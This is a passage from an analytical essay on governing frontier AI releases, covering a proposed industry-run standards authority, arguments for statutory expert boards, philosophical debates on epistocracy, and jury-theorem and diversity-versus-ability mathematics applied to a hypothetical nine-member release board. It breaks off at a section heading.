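A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), also oversees FINRA. Under a 1938 federal law, associations like FINRA must register with the SEC, and most firms that trade securities for the public must belong to one. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has disciplined. A firm that loses its appeal can go to a federal court.

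At first, the AI developers also wanted a body with federal oversight. Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that officials drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. According to the article, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

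On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write common rules for pre-release tests and incident reports and decide how outside auditors qualify, but its enforcement powers were still undefined (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

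At the start of December 2026, the authority was still a plan, and other basic matters were also undecided. The working group had not settled whether the authority would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the federal testing center. It had discussed possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not approached everyone on its list. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. 李 reports a worry that the authority could become a barrier to entry for competitors that had no part in writing its standards.

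The plan keeps FINRA's industry funding but not its supervision by the SEC. Nobody outside the authority would have to approve its standards, and a developer that thought a test unfair would have no public body to appeal to. No law would require membership, so a developer that expected to fail could decline to join.

### The Council on Foreign Relations critique

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) offered some of the most detailed criticism in July, when the proposal still included government supervision. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a U.S. think tank, they said that a body modeled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC could be reasonable, but they were concerned about what the proposal left undefined.

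Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings lost the public's trust. FINRA addresses this kind of conflict of interest by having a majority of public governors, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the governors who are supposed to represent the public acquire conflicts of their own. They therefore propose that the standards that define "safe" and "tested" be funded only from outside the industry, that developers pay for shared testing equipment, and that research institutes and civil-rights organizations carry out the evaluations.

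Developers now grant evaluators access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and evaluators can assess only what they are allowed to see. The article proposes putting funding and access, including access to models used only inside a company, into the same multiyear agreement, so that a developer can't quietly withdraw either. The body would also hold secrets about every leading model, which would make it a target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues want rules for classified findings in place before any such findings exist.

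They also doubt that allied governments would accept an American body funded by American companies as a judge of international standards, or that the public would trust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality, so they would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest organizations. Because the science of testing is immature, they would have the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and treat its early results as provisional.

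The proposal to separate the money seems the most valuable of these because it addresses the conflict directly instead of relying on board members' character. But the article doesn't identify who would supply the neutral funds. It also suggests that a small coalition of research and civil-society organizations help draft the design. That coalition may well be more impartial than the developers, but voters wouldn't have authorized it either.

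### Speed and knowledge

The main argument for self-regulation is speed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Developers may release a new generation of models before a legislature has dealt with the previous one, whereas a private body can rewrite a test without waiting for Congress.

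However, private bodies can be slow to start. Meta's Board took its first cases about two years after it was announced, and the standards authority that Hassabis proposed had not opened almost five months later. Their advantage in speed is clearer when an existing body needs to revise its rules, but a statute can provide much of the same flexibility by leaving technical details to the board.

The other argument is that developers know more. People who can test frontier models well increasingly work in the private sector, as Nguyen and colleagues accept, and the U.S. government has invested little in catching up. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A statutory board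 created now would probably have to borrow many of its testers from the industry it oversees.

A developer's engineers can explain a test to a board without voting on the result. Hassabis, who stopped running Google's AI efforts in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, made a related point in December when he launched a set of voluntary principles with King Charles III. He said the principles dealt with questions that "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

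### What a statute adds

The clearest advantage of a statute is that it can cover a developer that would never have volunteered, require it to hand over evidence, and penalize it for refusing. Meta's experience in Europe gives some idea of the difference. Its Oversight Board had asked for a way for users to explain themselves when they appealed, and later reported that Meta had introduced one for all its content rules. But in October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, issued a preliminary finding that Meta's complaints system didn't let users properly explain or support their appeals. Meta disputed the finding but eventually promised a text box for fuller explanations and up to three attachments. According to Punto Informatico's *DSA*, Meta has four months to deliver or may face a penalty.

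A statute also makes a board harder to abolish. Meta can let its Board's funding run out, and Google closed its council with an announcement, but Congress would have to pass another law to abolish a board it had created. The original statute would also authorize the board on behalf of the people a company's models might harm, which the company can't do itself.

Legal recognition doesn't guarantee strong powers, though. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) describes the work of a private body certified under the Digital Services Act to handle disputes between users and platforms. The body received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the cases where it could review the content. Under the Act it has a far larger caseload than Meta's Board, but its decisions aren't binding, whereas those of the board Meta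 created voluntarily are.

If the developer in the biological-weapons case had set up the nine-member board itself, it could have withheld the raw test results, and a competitor could have released a similar model while the members were still deliberating. An act of Congress could prevent both, but it would not settle what the evidence means. The groups of volunteers would still be too small to rule out chance, and the nine members would still have to decide how much that mattered.

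## The argument for rule by experts

The usual reason for giving the nine seats to specialists is that they are more likely to get the decision right. If their knowledge also gives them the right to decide, the arrangement is an epistocracy. Philosophers have argued about epistocracy since Plato, but mostly about kings and voters rather than regulators. Some of their best objections are weaker against a board that a legislature has created.

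### From Plato to Brennan

In Plato's *Republic*, the people who know what is good for the city hold all political authority, just as reason should rule the rest of the soul. The traditional comparison is with medicine, since nobody would settle a life-and-death question of treatment by a vote among people who know nothing about it. According to Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008), Socrates also thought that the wise had a special claim to rule, but he denied that anyone was wise enough. Aristotle pointed out that the wisest person might decide better together with the next wisest, even though the group's average wisdom would be lower than the wisest person's own. He still allowed that one person might be so much wiser than everyone else that consulting others would add nothing.

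John Stuart Mill proposed a milder version in 1861. Voters would have to be able to read, and people with more education would get extra votes, though Mill didn't want them to control Parliament. He feared that the least educated class, being the largest, could pass laws in its own interest without having to persuade anyone else. He also thought political institutions should recognize that some opinions are worth more than others.

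*Epistocracy and Public Interests* lists several other designs, such as electing a wise ruler for life, or choosing voters by lot and then training them. The American philosopher Jason Brennan is the best-known recent defender of epistocracy. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he argued for restricting the vote to competent citizens, perhaps through a written exam. His 2016 book *Against Democracy* discussed further options, including a council with a veto over legislation.

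### Estlund's three premises

Estlund, who opposes epistocracy, reconstructed the case for it in three premises:

- **Truth.** There are correct standards for judging political decisions, and they don't depend on the procedure that produced the decision.
- **Knowledge.** A relatively small number of people know those standards better than others do.
- **Authority.** Their better knowledge justifies giving them political authority over everyone else.

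Many supporters of democracy reject the truth premise because they fear that it leads to rule by whoever claims to know the truth. Estlund uses "true" in a very thin sense, in which if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. He thinks that rejecting the premise gives up too much. If no political decision were better than any other, democracy's value would have to lie entirely in the fairness of its procedure, but flipping a coin is just as fair as counting votes, and much cheaper. Similarly, there is no point in asking the board's nine members to read the file unless blocking the disputed model could be better or worse than releasing it.

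The knowledge premise is also hard to deny. It doesn't require that anyone be infallible or that people agree about who knows best. It is compatible with equal respect, because people who deserve equal respect can still differ in how well they judge as a result of their upbringing and education.

However, Estlund is referring to knowledge of how to judge political decisions, which a biologist's training doesn't provide. Some people may well be wiser than others about how much risk a useful model is worth, but there is no particular reason to think biologists are especially likely to be among them.

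Estlund accepts the first two premises, at least for the sake of argument, but rejects the authority premise. Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's skill, and most citizens never consented to their government. An expert who is asked "you may be right, but who made you boss?" has to give a reason beyond being right, and Estlund needs a principle to explain why greater wisdom isn't enough.

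### Acceptable to whom?

Under that principle, the qualified acceptability requirement, nobody has legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. This generalizes Rawls's appeal to reasonable citizens, and Estlund deliberately leaves open exactly which views are qualified.

If every objection counted, a racist who rejected equal voting rights could defeat the justification for them. Still, some people find it elitist to disqualify any view. Others think that only correct objections should count. Estlund replies that even if the pope knew God's will, it wouldn't follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The atheists' objection would still count even if it were mistaken.

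Under this requirement, greater wisdom can justify someone's rule only if the claim that they are wiser is beyond qualified objection, and Estlund thinks that no such claim about a group of citizens could be. One objection is that sane and decent people also have doubts about democracy. Estlund answers that majority rule subjects the minority to the majority on each vote, whereas unequal voting rights formally and permanently subject some people to others, so anyone who wants to add that inequality has to justify it. In a separate paper, Estlund considers whether people have a right against "asymmetrical" subjection of this kind, even when some know better than others what the law should be.

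Critics object to the requirement on several grounds. Mulligan argues in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015) that Estlund's objections would also rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement. According to Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016), Lippert-Rasmussen doubts in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) that the requirement blocks all forms of epistocracy, and another critic doubts that there is any principled way to separate qualified from disqualified views.

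A developer's chief executive might sincerely think that the board's biologists are alarmists. If that is a qualified point of view, a board that based its authority on its members' wisdom would fail Estlund's requirement. The board can instead base its authority on how it was created. Its members hold an office, as judges do, and they have the same vote as every other citizen for the legislature that created it. The executive could accept that as a reason for the board's power while still thinking its biologists were wrong.

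### The demographic objection

Mill's proposal to give educated people more votes is the hardest for Estlund to reject, because Estlund grants that a good education tends to help a population govern itself more wisely, and that nobody could reasonably deny this. He answers that educated people may also disproportionately have other features that damage their judgment, and that the damage may outweigh the benefit of their education. In the American South, for example, literacy tests kept many poor Black citizens from voting. Even if the remaining voters were better informed on average, elections lost the perspective of people with direct experience of one of the country's worst injustices.

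A defender of Mill could try to correct the sample by giving the extra votes only to a selection of educated people that matched the population in race, class and gender. But that group might still be biased in ways a census doesn't measure. It might contain an unusual number of racists, or share a distortion that nobody has thought to look for. Estlund thinks the objector doesn't have to prove this, because the suspicion is hard to dismiss as crazy or malicious given how privileged groups have ruled in the past.

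This makes the objection very hard to refute, but it could also be raised against almost any way of choosing decision-makers, including elections, which favor candidates who can raise money and speak well on television. The objection is more useful when someone can say what the bias is likely to be, as they can for a board of AI specialists. Many people who are able to test frontier models have worked for the developers or studied with their staff, and they may have the same ideas about which dangers are realistic. Balancing the nine members by gender or region wouldn't change that.

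In a passage that Brennan quotes, Estlund accepts that giving the right issues to the right experts would lead to better decisions. The difficulty is knowing, and justifying to the public, "which experts to rely on for which issues".

### The competence principle

Brennan's argument starts with three juries. One convicts a defendant after ignoring the evidence, another because of a conspiracy theory, and the third because the defendant is a Muslim. None of these verdicts should bind the defendant, even if the defendant is guilty. Brennan derives the competence principle from such cases. It holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, because of a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. The same applies if a generally competent body makes the particular decision incompetently or unreasonably.

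A jury with an excellent record therefore can't use that record to defend one careless verdict. A lucky result doesn't excuse a bad method either. A physician who consults a witch doctor and happens to prescribe the right drug has still wronged the patient. Brennan applies the principle to police officers, judges, politicians and central bankers, and then to voters. Each voter in an electorate of *n* people holds only 1/*n* of the formal power, but Brennan asks why an ignorant voter should have even that much power over anyone else.

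The "boss" reply doesn't directly answer this argument, because Brennan never claims that experts should be bosses. He replaces Estlund's authority premise with an "anti-authority tenet", under which a person's ignorance, incompetence or moral unreasonableness about politics justifies *not* giving them authority over others. An epistocrat who argues this way can ask what makes the incompetent voter boss.

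Even so, once an exam has excluded some citizens, those who passed still make laws for those who failed. Brennan says explicitly that the competence principle doesn't explain what gives them the right to do so. He also accepts Estlund's acceptability requirement, and argues on the assumption that a voting exam would violate it. Someone who failed the exam might still vote well by following the advice of a well-informed sister. A test of economics might exclude a voter who reasonably thought that civil liberties mattered far more in that election. Brennan therefore concludes only that restricted voting, though it may be unjust, is less unjust than universal suffrage and would probably have better results.

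The principle is less controversial for a statutory board than for elections, since few people object to minimum standards for officials. A board that couldn't tell whether the difference between the two groups of volunteers might be due to chance would fall short of it, and so would a ruling by nine excellent scientists who hadn't read the file. But Brennan's wording protects the developer better than the public, because a refusal uses force to stop the developer from selling its product, while an approval doesn't force anyone to do anything, even if it exposes millions of people to danger. Brennan's underlying reason, that people have a right not to be exposed to undue risk, applies to refusals and approvals alike.

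However, the principle sets only a minimum. It is not a reason to prefer nine professors to nine competent people from other backgrounds who have a good technical staff.

### A council that can only say no

In *Against Democracy*, Brennan discusses an "epistocratic veto", under which all citizens keep an equal vote and elect a legislature as usual. A council whose members have passed a demanding competency exam can strike down laws but can't make them. According to the Cato Institute, the council could veto any democratic decision. In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey (2017) suggests that this could count as a form of limited epistocracy, because the council can only block decisions.

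The nine-member board has a similar power over releases. It can keep a model off the market, but it can't make the developer build a safer one. The important difference is that the board overrules only a company, and Congress could reverse its refusal by passing a law allowing the release. Brennan's council could overrule the elected representatives of the whole country, and could also strike down any law they passed in response. The council would also need competence in everything from taxation to war, and it would be much harder to agree on an exam for that than on a test of whether someone can evaluate an experiment.

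A legislature that gives a board only a veto may still be giving it some power to make rules. If developers need the board's approval and the board approves only models with a particular safeguard, every developer will add that safeguard. Brennan's council could influence bills in the same way by telling legislators what it would accept.

Brennan divides citizens into uninterested "hobbits", partisan "hooligans" and rational "vulcans". Brookings' *Rise of the libertarian technocrats* objects that he doesn't explain why hobbits and hooligans would regard the vulcans' power as legitimate, or what would make voters trust proceedings they don't understand. The statutory board can partly answer the first objection by pointing to the act that created it, but the second applies to it as much as to the council.

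### Obeying experts and appointing them

Viehoff thinks that people who discuss epistocracy often confuse two claims. One is that people must obey experts because they are experts. The other is that experts should fill offices whose authority comes from something other than expertise.

Viehoff rejects the claim about obedience with an argument that is closer to Raz's idea that an authority must serve the people it directs, and that doesn't rely on Estlund's requirement. If a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board can explain resuscitation but can't perform it, another passenger ought to follow the doctor's instructions because they make up for what that passenger doesn't know. But this works only if people can identify the expert more reliably than they can judge the question themselves. Otherwise they replace one unreliable judgment with another. For political authority,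 most people must also be able to identify the same expert.

People can agree fairly easily on who is a good shoemaker, because even those who can't make shoes can tell whether a pair fits. But making laws takes moral judgment, because laws are supposed to settle what people should do all things considered. People can check someone's record of moral judgments only against their own considered views, so citizens who disagree about morality will pick different experts.

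They could all follow some visible mark of expertise instead, such as a title, just as children obey their parents without knowing why parents usually judge better. But once a title brings power and money, people have a reason to acquire it without the knowledge. The people who obey it can't tell when it has stopped indicating expertise, and its holders have little reason to tell them.

Viehoff sees no reason why experts should be entitled to power rather than, say, a Nobel Prize. But a weaker claim about offices still holds: if an office already has authority, the people under it are better off when a more reliable person holds it, even if they can't identify that person themselves. Whoever makes the appointment still has to allow for mistakes about who is reliable. This matters most for people who write rules meant to last for decades, because the problems and the abilities needed to solve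 them may change.

In a footnote, Viehoff sets aside a case that is very close to the board's. Suppose citizens have a democratically imposed duty to minimize the spread of infectious diseases, and the best way to do so is to follow the government's chief scientist. The chief scientist may then have authority over them, because the goal is already settled. Similarly, if Congress had set a limit on how much help a model could give with a weapon, the nine members would mainly be judging whether the model exceeded it. If Congress left them to set the limit, they would be making the kind of moral judgment for which, Viehoff argues, expertise can't command general obedience. Their ruling could still be binding, but only because of the office they held.

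### Jeffrey's limited epistocracy

Jeffrey defends rule by experts within narrow fields. Jeffrey defines a "specialized institution" as one with the best available knowledge of a subject that isn't primarily political, where outsiders couldn't work out that knowledge for themselves even with enough time and all the research. Others therefore have reason to believe what it reports about that subject. Its decisions bind citizens, are backed by the state's coercive power, and don't need approval from any elected official.

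An institution like this avoids some of the difficulties of a general epistocracy. Nobody has to decide who is politically wise, because epidemiologists and climate scientists already have standards for who is an expert in their field. The institution can combine knowledge from several disciplines when no individual has mastered them all, and it can act quickly. Jeffrey's example is the U.S. Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and its response to Hurricane Katrina. Critics blamed FEMA's director, a presidential appointee, for inexperience, and local politicians for declaring an emergency too slowly. Jeffrey imagines merging FEMA with the National Weather Service, so that a finding by the forecasters would trigger the agency's powers automatically.

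Jeffrey argues that such an institution could be legitimate because it would restrict people's freedom only for good reasons and would be less exposed than elected officials to lobbyists and party politics. The second claim is too optimistic, because careers, research funders and former employers can also influence specialists.

The objection Jeffrey takes most seriously is about political inclusion. Suppose the head of a laboratory tells students that their project will fail, but can't explain why in terms they understand. They have reason to believe the head, and to obey if the head cancels the project. They could find good grounds for disagreeing only by running the experiments the head has forbidden. Citizens under a specialized institution may be in the same position. During the Ebola epidemic in Liberia in 2014, many people preferred spiritual healers and traditional burials that helped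 the disease spread. Jeffrey thinks they should have deferred to the medical experts, but notes that this left them no reasonable way to contest the rules. The philosopher Cristina Lafont has criticized such deference more broadly as a threat to democratic self-government.

One could reply that experts supply facts rather than values. A citizen can accept everything climate scientists say about air travel and still think the state should deal with poverty first. Jeffrey agrees up to a point, but adds that people often ignore orders when they reject the values behind them, which makes expert rule less effective, and effectiveness was supposed to be its main attraction.

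Jeffrey's solution is to restrict the form of the institution's orders. Under the "Conditional Form Thesis", an order should offer different actions to people with different values:

*If you hold value p, do A; if you hold the contrary value q, do B.*

Citizens have to accept the facts but can choose what to do in light of them. Jeffrey compares this to a dinner guest who intends to bring flowers and then realizes that stopping at the shop would mean arriving late. The guest can skip the flowers or accept being late. The only irrational course is to keep intending both to bring flowers and to be on time. Philosophers call such a requirement "wide in scope", because it rules out a combination without specifying which part to give up.

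The first version of the thesis has a loophole. The Liberian authorities could have ordered people who trusted Western medicine to evacuate, and people who preferred traditional healing to stay and pay a fine toward the evacuation. That order offers a choice, but it makes a religious minority pay for the majority's safety, and some people couldn't afford the fine. The revised version therefore requires that each person be able to take either option willingly, without giving up reasonable fundamental commitments.

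Jeffrey also uses this revision to answer the demographic objection. In 2013, white men held 51 percent of U.S. jobs in science and engineering, so expert institutions might well overlook other people's concerns. Real options would at least let those people live by their own values. This is only a partial answer, because the same experts would still decide which options to offer.

### Testing the condition on a release decision

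Jeffrey's condition works well for something like a limit on each person's carbon emissions, which one person might meet by flying less and another by driving less. It is much harder to apply to a decision about whether a developer may release a model.

The board could at least give the developer a choice instead of simply refusing. The developer could release the model only to vetted laboratories, add stronger safeguards and have outsiders attack them, or wait while evaluators repeated the test with larger groups. A company that needed revenue quickly might prefer the limited release, and one that wanted to reach the general public might prefer to wait. If all three options were practical, the order would come close to meeting Jeffrey's condition with respect to the developer.

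It still wouldn't meet the condition for the public. A patient may hope the model will speed up medical research, while a neighbor thinks no added risk of an epidemic is acceptable. They can't each choose the outcome that fits their values, because the neighbor can refuse to use the model but can't opt out of an epidemic. Letting only laboratories use the model might be a sensible compromise, but the board would have chosen it for both of them. Jeffrey's condition suits duties that people can carry out separately, but releasing a model creates a risk that everyone shares.

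Jeffrey would accept a different rule if it left people as much room for their own values. The board would have to provide that room without a menu of options, perhaps by giving people a say in the standard of risk before the vote or a way to challenge the ruling. Jeffrey also suggests that an institution's lack of diversity matters less when its field is narrow. This is less reassuring for a general-purpose model, because a refusal based on biology also withholds the model from teachers, programmers and accountants.

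### Who chooses an AI system's values

Philosophers have had a similar argument about the values developers build into AI systems. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish "epistocratic" approaches, which rely on moral theories or moral experts, from "democratic" ones, in which the people affected choose the values. They discuss Gabriel and Keeling's worry that imposing one moral scheme on everyone could amount to domination, and Huang, Papyshev and Wong's worry that without a democratic process AI would serve particular groups.

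Schuster and Kilov argued that the current democratic proposals aren't really democratic. The proposals they criticized included collecting many people's moral judgments, training a model on human feedback, and training it on a written list of principles. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into a system, not for choosing those values. A company could use a list of principles written by philosophers or one the public had voted for. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that any company has chosen its values democratically.

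Steingrüber and Baum then ask what a democratic process would add. Reasonable people disagree about values, whether any values are correct, and how anyone could find the correct ones. Developers therefore can't justify their choice simply by proving that it is right, but a democratic process could provide a political justification. However, the rules of that process also depend on values that someone could reject, and what everyone can agree on may be too little to regulate an AI system effectively. Experts might have another defense. They could assign each moral theory a probability, weight the theory's rating of each option by that probability, and choose the option with the highest total.

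The authors also point out that a system's values don't coerce people who can easily switch to another system. An assistant that refuses to buy meat is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket, as long as other assistants are available. They conclude that the best approach, at least for some uses, may combine expert judgment and public participation with safeguards against monopoly. A statutory board can't rely on competition in the same way, because a developer it rules against can't go to another regulator, and people who fear an epidemic can't choose a different level of risk. Release decisions therefore need a political justification more than the design of an ordinary assistant does.

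Sean Donahue's *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* considers government by AI itself. According to Stone's summary, Donahue argues that even if the common objections to epistocracy don't apply to such a government, it would deny peoples the opportunity for collective moral achievement. For example, a country that reached a fair limit on risk by debating it would have achieved something that it wouldn't have if a wise ruler had set the same limit.

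This objection applies more strongly to a board that chooses the limit than to one that interprets the test, because calculating whether a result could be due to chance involves little moral achievement. It also doesn't count against every kind of expert board, since voters who set one up to protect themselves and people in other countries might reasonably see that as a collective achievement too.

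### Epistocracy and delegation

A board made up entirely of experts isn't necessarily an epistocracy. Under Jeffrey's definition, an institution that gets its authority from elected officials is not epistocratic, however much its members know. Jeffrey therefore doubts that independent agencies in the United States qualify, because the president and Congress could just as well have given the agencies' powers to a think tank run by a legislator's family. Jeffrey suggests that the World Trade Organization, which ruled on a European ban on seal products, might qualify. But governments had agreed by treaty to accept the organization's rulings, so its authority probably didn't come from expertise alone.

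The nine-member board holds delegated power, which belongs to the seat rather than to the person in it. If a retired judge took the biologist's seat, the biologist's vote would pass to the judge. In a true epistocracy, the biologist would keep the right to decide, because that right would come from expertise. Delegation also lets ordinary opponents of a ruling campaign for a Congress that will narrow the board's powers, without first having to prove that they understand the test better than the board's members.

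Landa and Pevnick (2019) soften the contrast in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, arguing that representative democracy can be defended as a special form of epistocracy, but not as a system in which no citizens rule over others. If they are right, a legislature that delegates to experts extends what elections already do. The board still differs from Plato's rulers because voters can remove the legislators, who can change or abolish the board.

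This control can become weak, because Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to abolish the board against the president's wishes. A board that the president liked could therefore survive with the support of just over a third of either chamber. If a constitutional amendment protected the board from repeal, the board would be much closer to Brennan's council, although its field would be narrower.

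Legislators can also keep the power to abolish a board but lose the ability to judge whether they should. The test results in the biological-weapons case might be secret, and the only outsiders able to interpret them might work for developers. A congressional committee would then have to take the board's word that its ruling was sound. The board's legal authority would still come from Congress, but in practice Congress would defer to the board because the board knew more.

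The rules for appointments could have a similar effect. Jeffrey would prefer scientific communities, rather than the president, to assess who is qualified to run expert agencies. If the board's members also chose their own successors, after some years no elected official would have chosen anyone on it. And if the act told the board only to "keep AI safe", its members would decide both what the test showed and how much risk the country should accept. Congress could still repeal the act, but until it did, the nine members would have little to justify the level of risk they chose except their claim to know better.

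## Whether groups of experts judge better than others

Estlund largely grants that some people know better than others, but nine knowledgeable people can still make bad decisions together. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which a group is more accurate than its members. Since 2022, researchers have compared specialists in AI and biology with skilled generalists on questions whose answers later became known.

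### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest of these results in 1785. It concerns a group that votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two assumptions:

- **Competence.** Every voter has the same probability of being right, and that probability is greater than one half.
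- **Independence.** Whether one voter is right tells you nothing about whether another is.

If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and the probability approaches 1. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased toward the correct answer, and more tosses make it more likely that most come up correct.

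Suppose each of the board's nine members is right 70 percent of the time. The probability that at least five are right is

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.90

so the board would be right about 90 percent of the time, well above any of its members.

Independence is the harder assumption to meet. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but they still share evidence, training and methods, so whatever misleads one will probably mislead the others. In the biological-weapons case, all nine read the same file from the same evaluators. Suppose that half the time the members judge independently, which makes the board right 90 percent of the time, and half the time they all follow one source that is right 70 percent of the time. The board's overall accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70, or about 80 percent. Adding members would hardly help, because the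 board would still follow one source half the time. Even a million members would raise its accuracy only to 85 percent.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a more realistic version of the jury theorem, in which misleading evidence can make voters do worse than chance. It assumes that voters are at least as likely to beat chance by any given margin as to fall short of it by that margin. Larger groups are still more reliable, but they don't become infallible. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the disputed test would mislead most careful readers, a board of ninety would be more likely to get it wrong than a board of nine.

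Members who are accurate overall can also make a board that misses most dangerous models. Suppose that one model in twenty is dangerous, and that each member approves 95 percent of the safe models but flags only 30 percent of the dangerous ones. Each member is right about 92 percent of the time, but a majority vote of nine members would flag only about 10 percent of the dangerous models, which is worse than one member acting alone. Many versions of the theorem therefore require voters to be better than chance both when the model is dangerous and when it is safe.

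Adding weaker members can make a group worse. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time does better alone than on a committee with two people who are each right 60 percent of the time, because the majority of that committee would be right only 79 percent of the time. This seems to favor a small board of the best experts, but only if whoever appoints them can tell who the best are.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether the model would help someone make a weapon is such a question, even if nobody can be sure of the answer, but whether the benefits justify the risk may not be. If five members vote on the first question and four on the second, adding up their votes doesn't give a reliable answer to either.

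### Averaging estimates

Members may have to estimate a quantity before they vote, such as the percentage of novices who could complete a difficult step with the model's help. A simple identity, the diversity prediction theorem, describes what happens when they average their estimates. If *sᵢ* is each person's estimate, *c* the average of the estimates, *t* the true value and *n* the number of people, then

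(c − t)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − t)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)²

The group's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their estimates. This follows from writing each member's error as (sᵢ − c) + (c − t), squaring it, and averaging over the members. The cross terms add up to zero because deviations from an average always do.

If three board members estimate 10, 20 and 60 percent when the truth is 20 percent, their average is 30 percent and the group's squared error is 100. Their individual squared errors are 100, 0 and 1,600, which average 566.7. The spread of their estimates, measured as the average squared distance from 30, is 466.7. Subtracting the spread from the average individual error gives the group's squared error of 100.

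It follows that the average estimate is never worse, by this measure, than a typical member's. It can still be much worse than the best member's, and in this example the second member was exactly right. The theorem also does not show that a group should seek out disagreement. If the third member had said 90 instead of 60, the spread would have risen to 1,266.7, but the group's squared error would have quadrupled to 400, because the same change made that member less accurate. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) accuses Scott Page, a social scientist who promoted the theorem, of a basic mathematical error about it, and argues that ability and diversity play unequal roles in it.

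### Can diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) make a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated a search for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each "problem solver" was a list of three jumps, such as 1, 4 and 11 places to the right. It moved whenever a jump led to a higher value and stopped when none did. In a group, the next solver started where the last one had stopped, until no solver could find a higher value.

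With jumps of up to 12 places, the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while ten solvers picked at random reached 94.53. The best solvers had similar jumps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved a general theorem that a large enough random group will beat an equally large group of top performers under four conditions. No solver ever makes a solution worse, none can always find the best one, for any solution short of the best some solver can improve it, and one solver is better on average than all the others.

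The political theorist Hélène Landemore made this result central to the case for "open democracy", arguing that larger and more varied groups make better decisions than a few able people do. If she is right, a board of nine leading biologists could make worse decisions than a more mixed board.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson thinks the theorem shows almost nothing. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), she found that it is false as stated, because it needs an extra assumption that no two solutions have the same value. The corrected version depends on allowing a group to contain copies of the same solver. With six solvers, a group of fifty picked by rolling a die fifty times will almost certainly contain all six. If the die is rolled 10,000 times and the fifty best solvers are kept, they will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best one. The theorem's assumptions guarantee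 that all six together always succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails. The random group therefore wins, but employers and legislatures don't choose between a complete set of candidates and fifty copies of one.

Thompson also repeated the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the median random group, so diversity in that sense probably wasn't what made the random groups successful.

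Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but point out that it concerns very large groups and doesn't show how a manager should pick a real team. When they repeated the simulation, the members of the random group together had all twelve possible jumps nearly half the time, so the group could search exhaustively. The simulation also used random values, which left no pattern for an expert to learn. When they added a pattern, the most able solvers did better in small groups on simpler tasks, while random groups had a slight advantage in larger groups on more complex ones.

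A board of nine is small, but its problem is complex, so these results don't clearly favor either diversity or ability. The kind of task may be a better guide. According to research reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity tends to matter more when people estimate a quantity, and ability matters more when they solve difficult technical problems. So a mixed group might be good at estimating how often novices would succeed, but the board would still want an able statistician to check the evaluators' data analysis.

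A deeper problem with applying any of these models to a release decision is that board members have no agreed score for their options. The simulated solvers all agree on the value of each point, so they recognize an improvement as soon as one of them finds it. On a board, a biologist may sincerely think that a statistician's new reading of the test is worse than the old one. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems of this kind, where it is hard to demonstrate that an answer is right.

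### Trading one error for another

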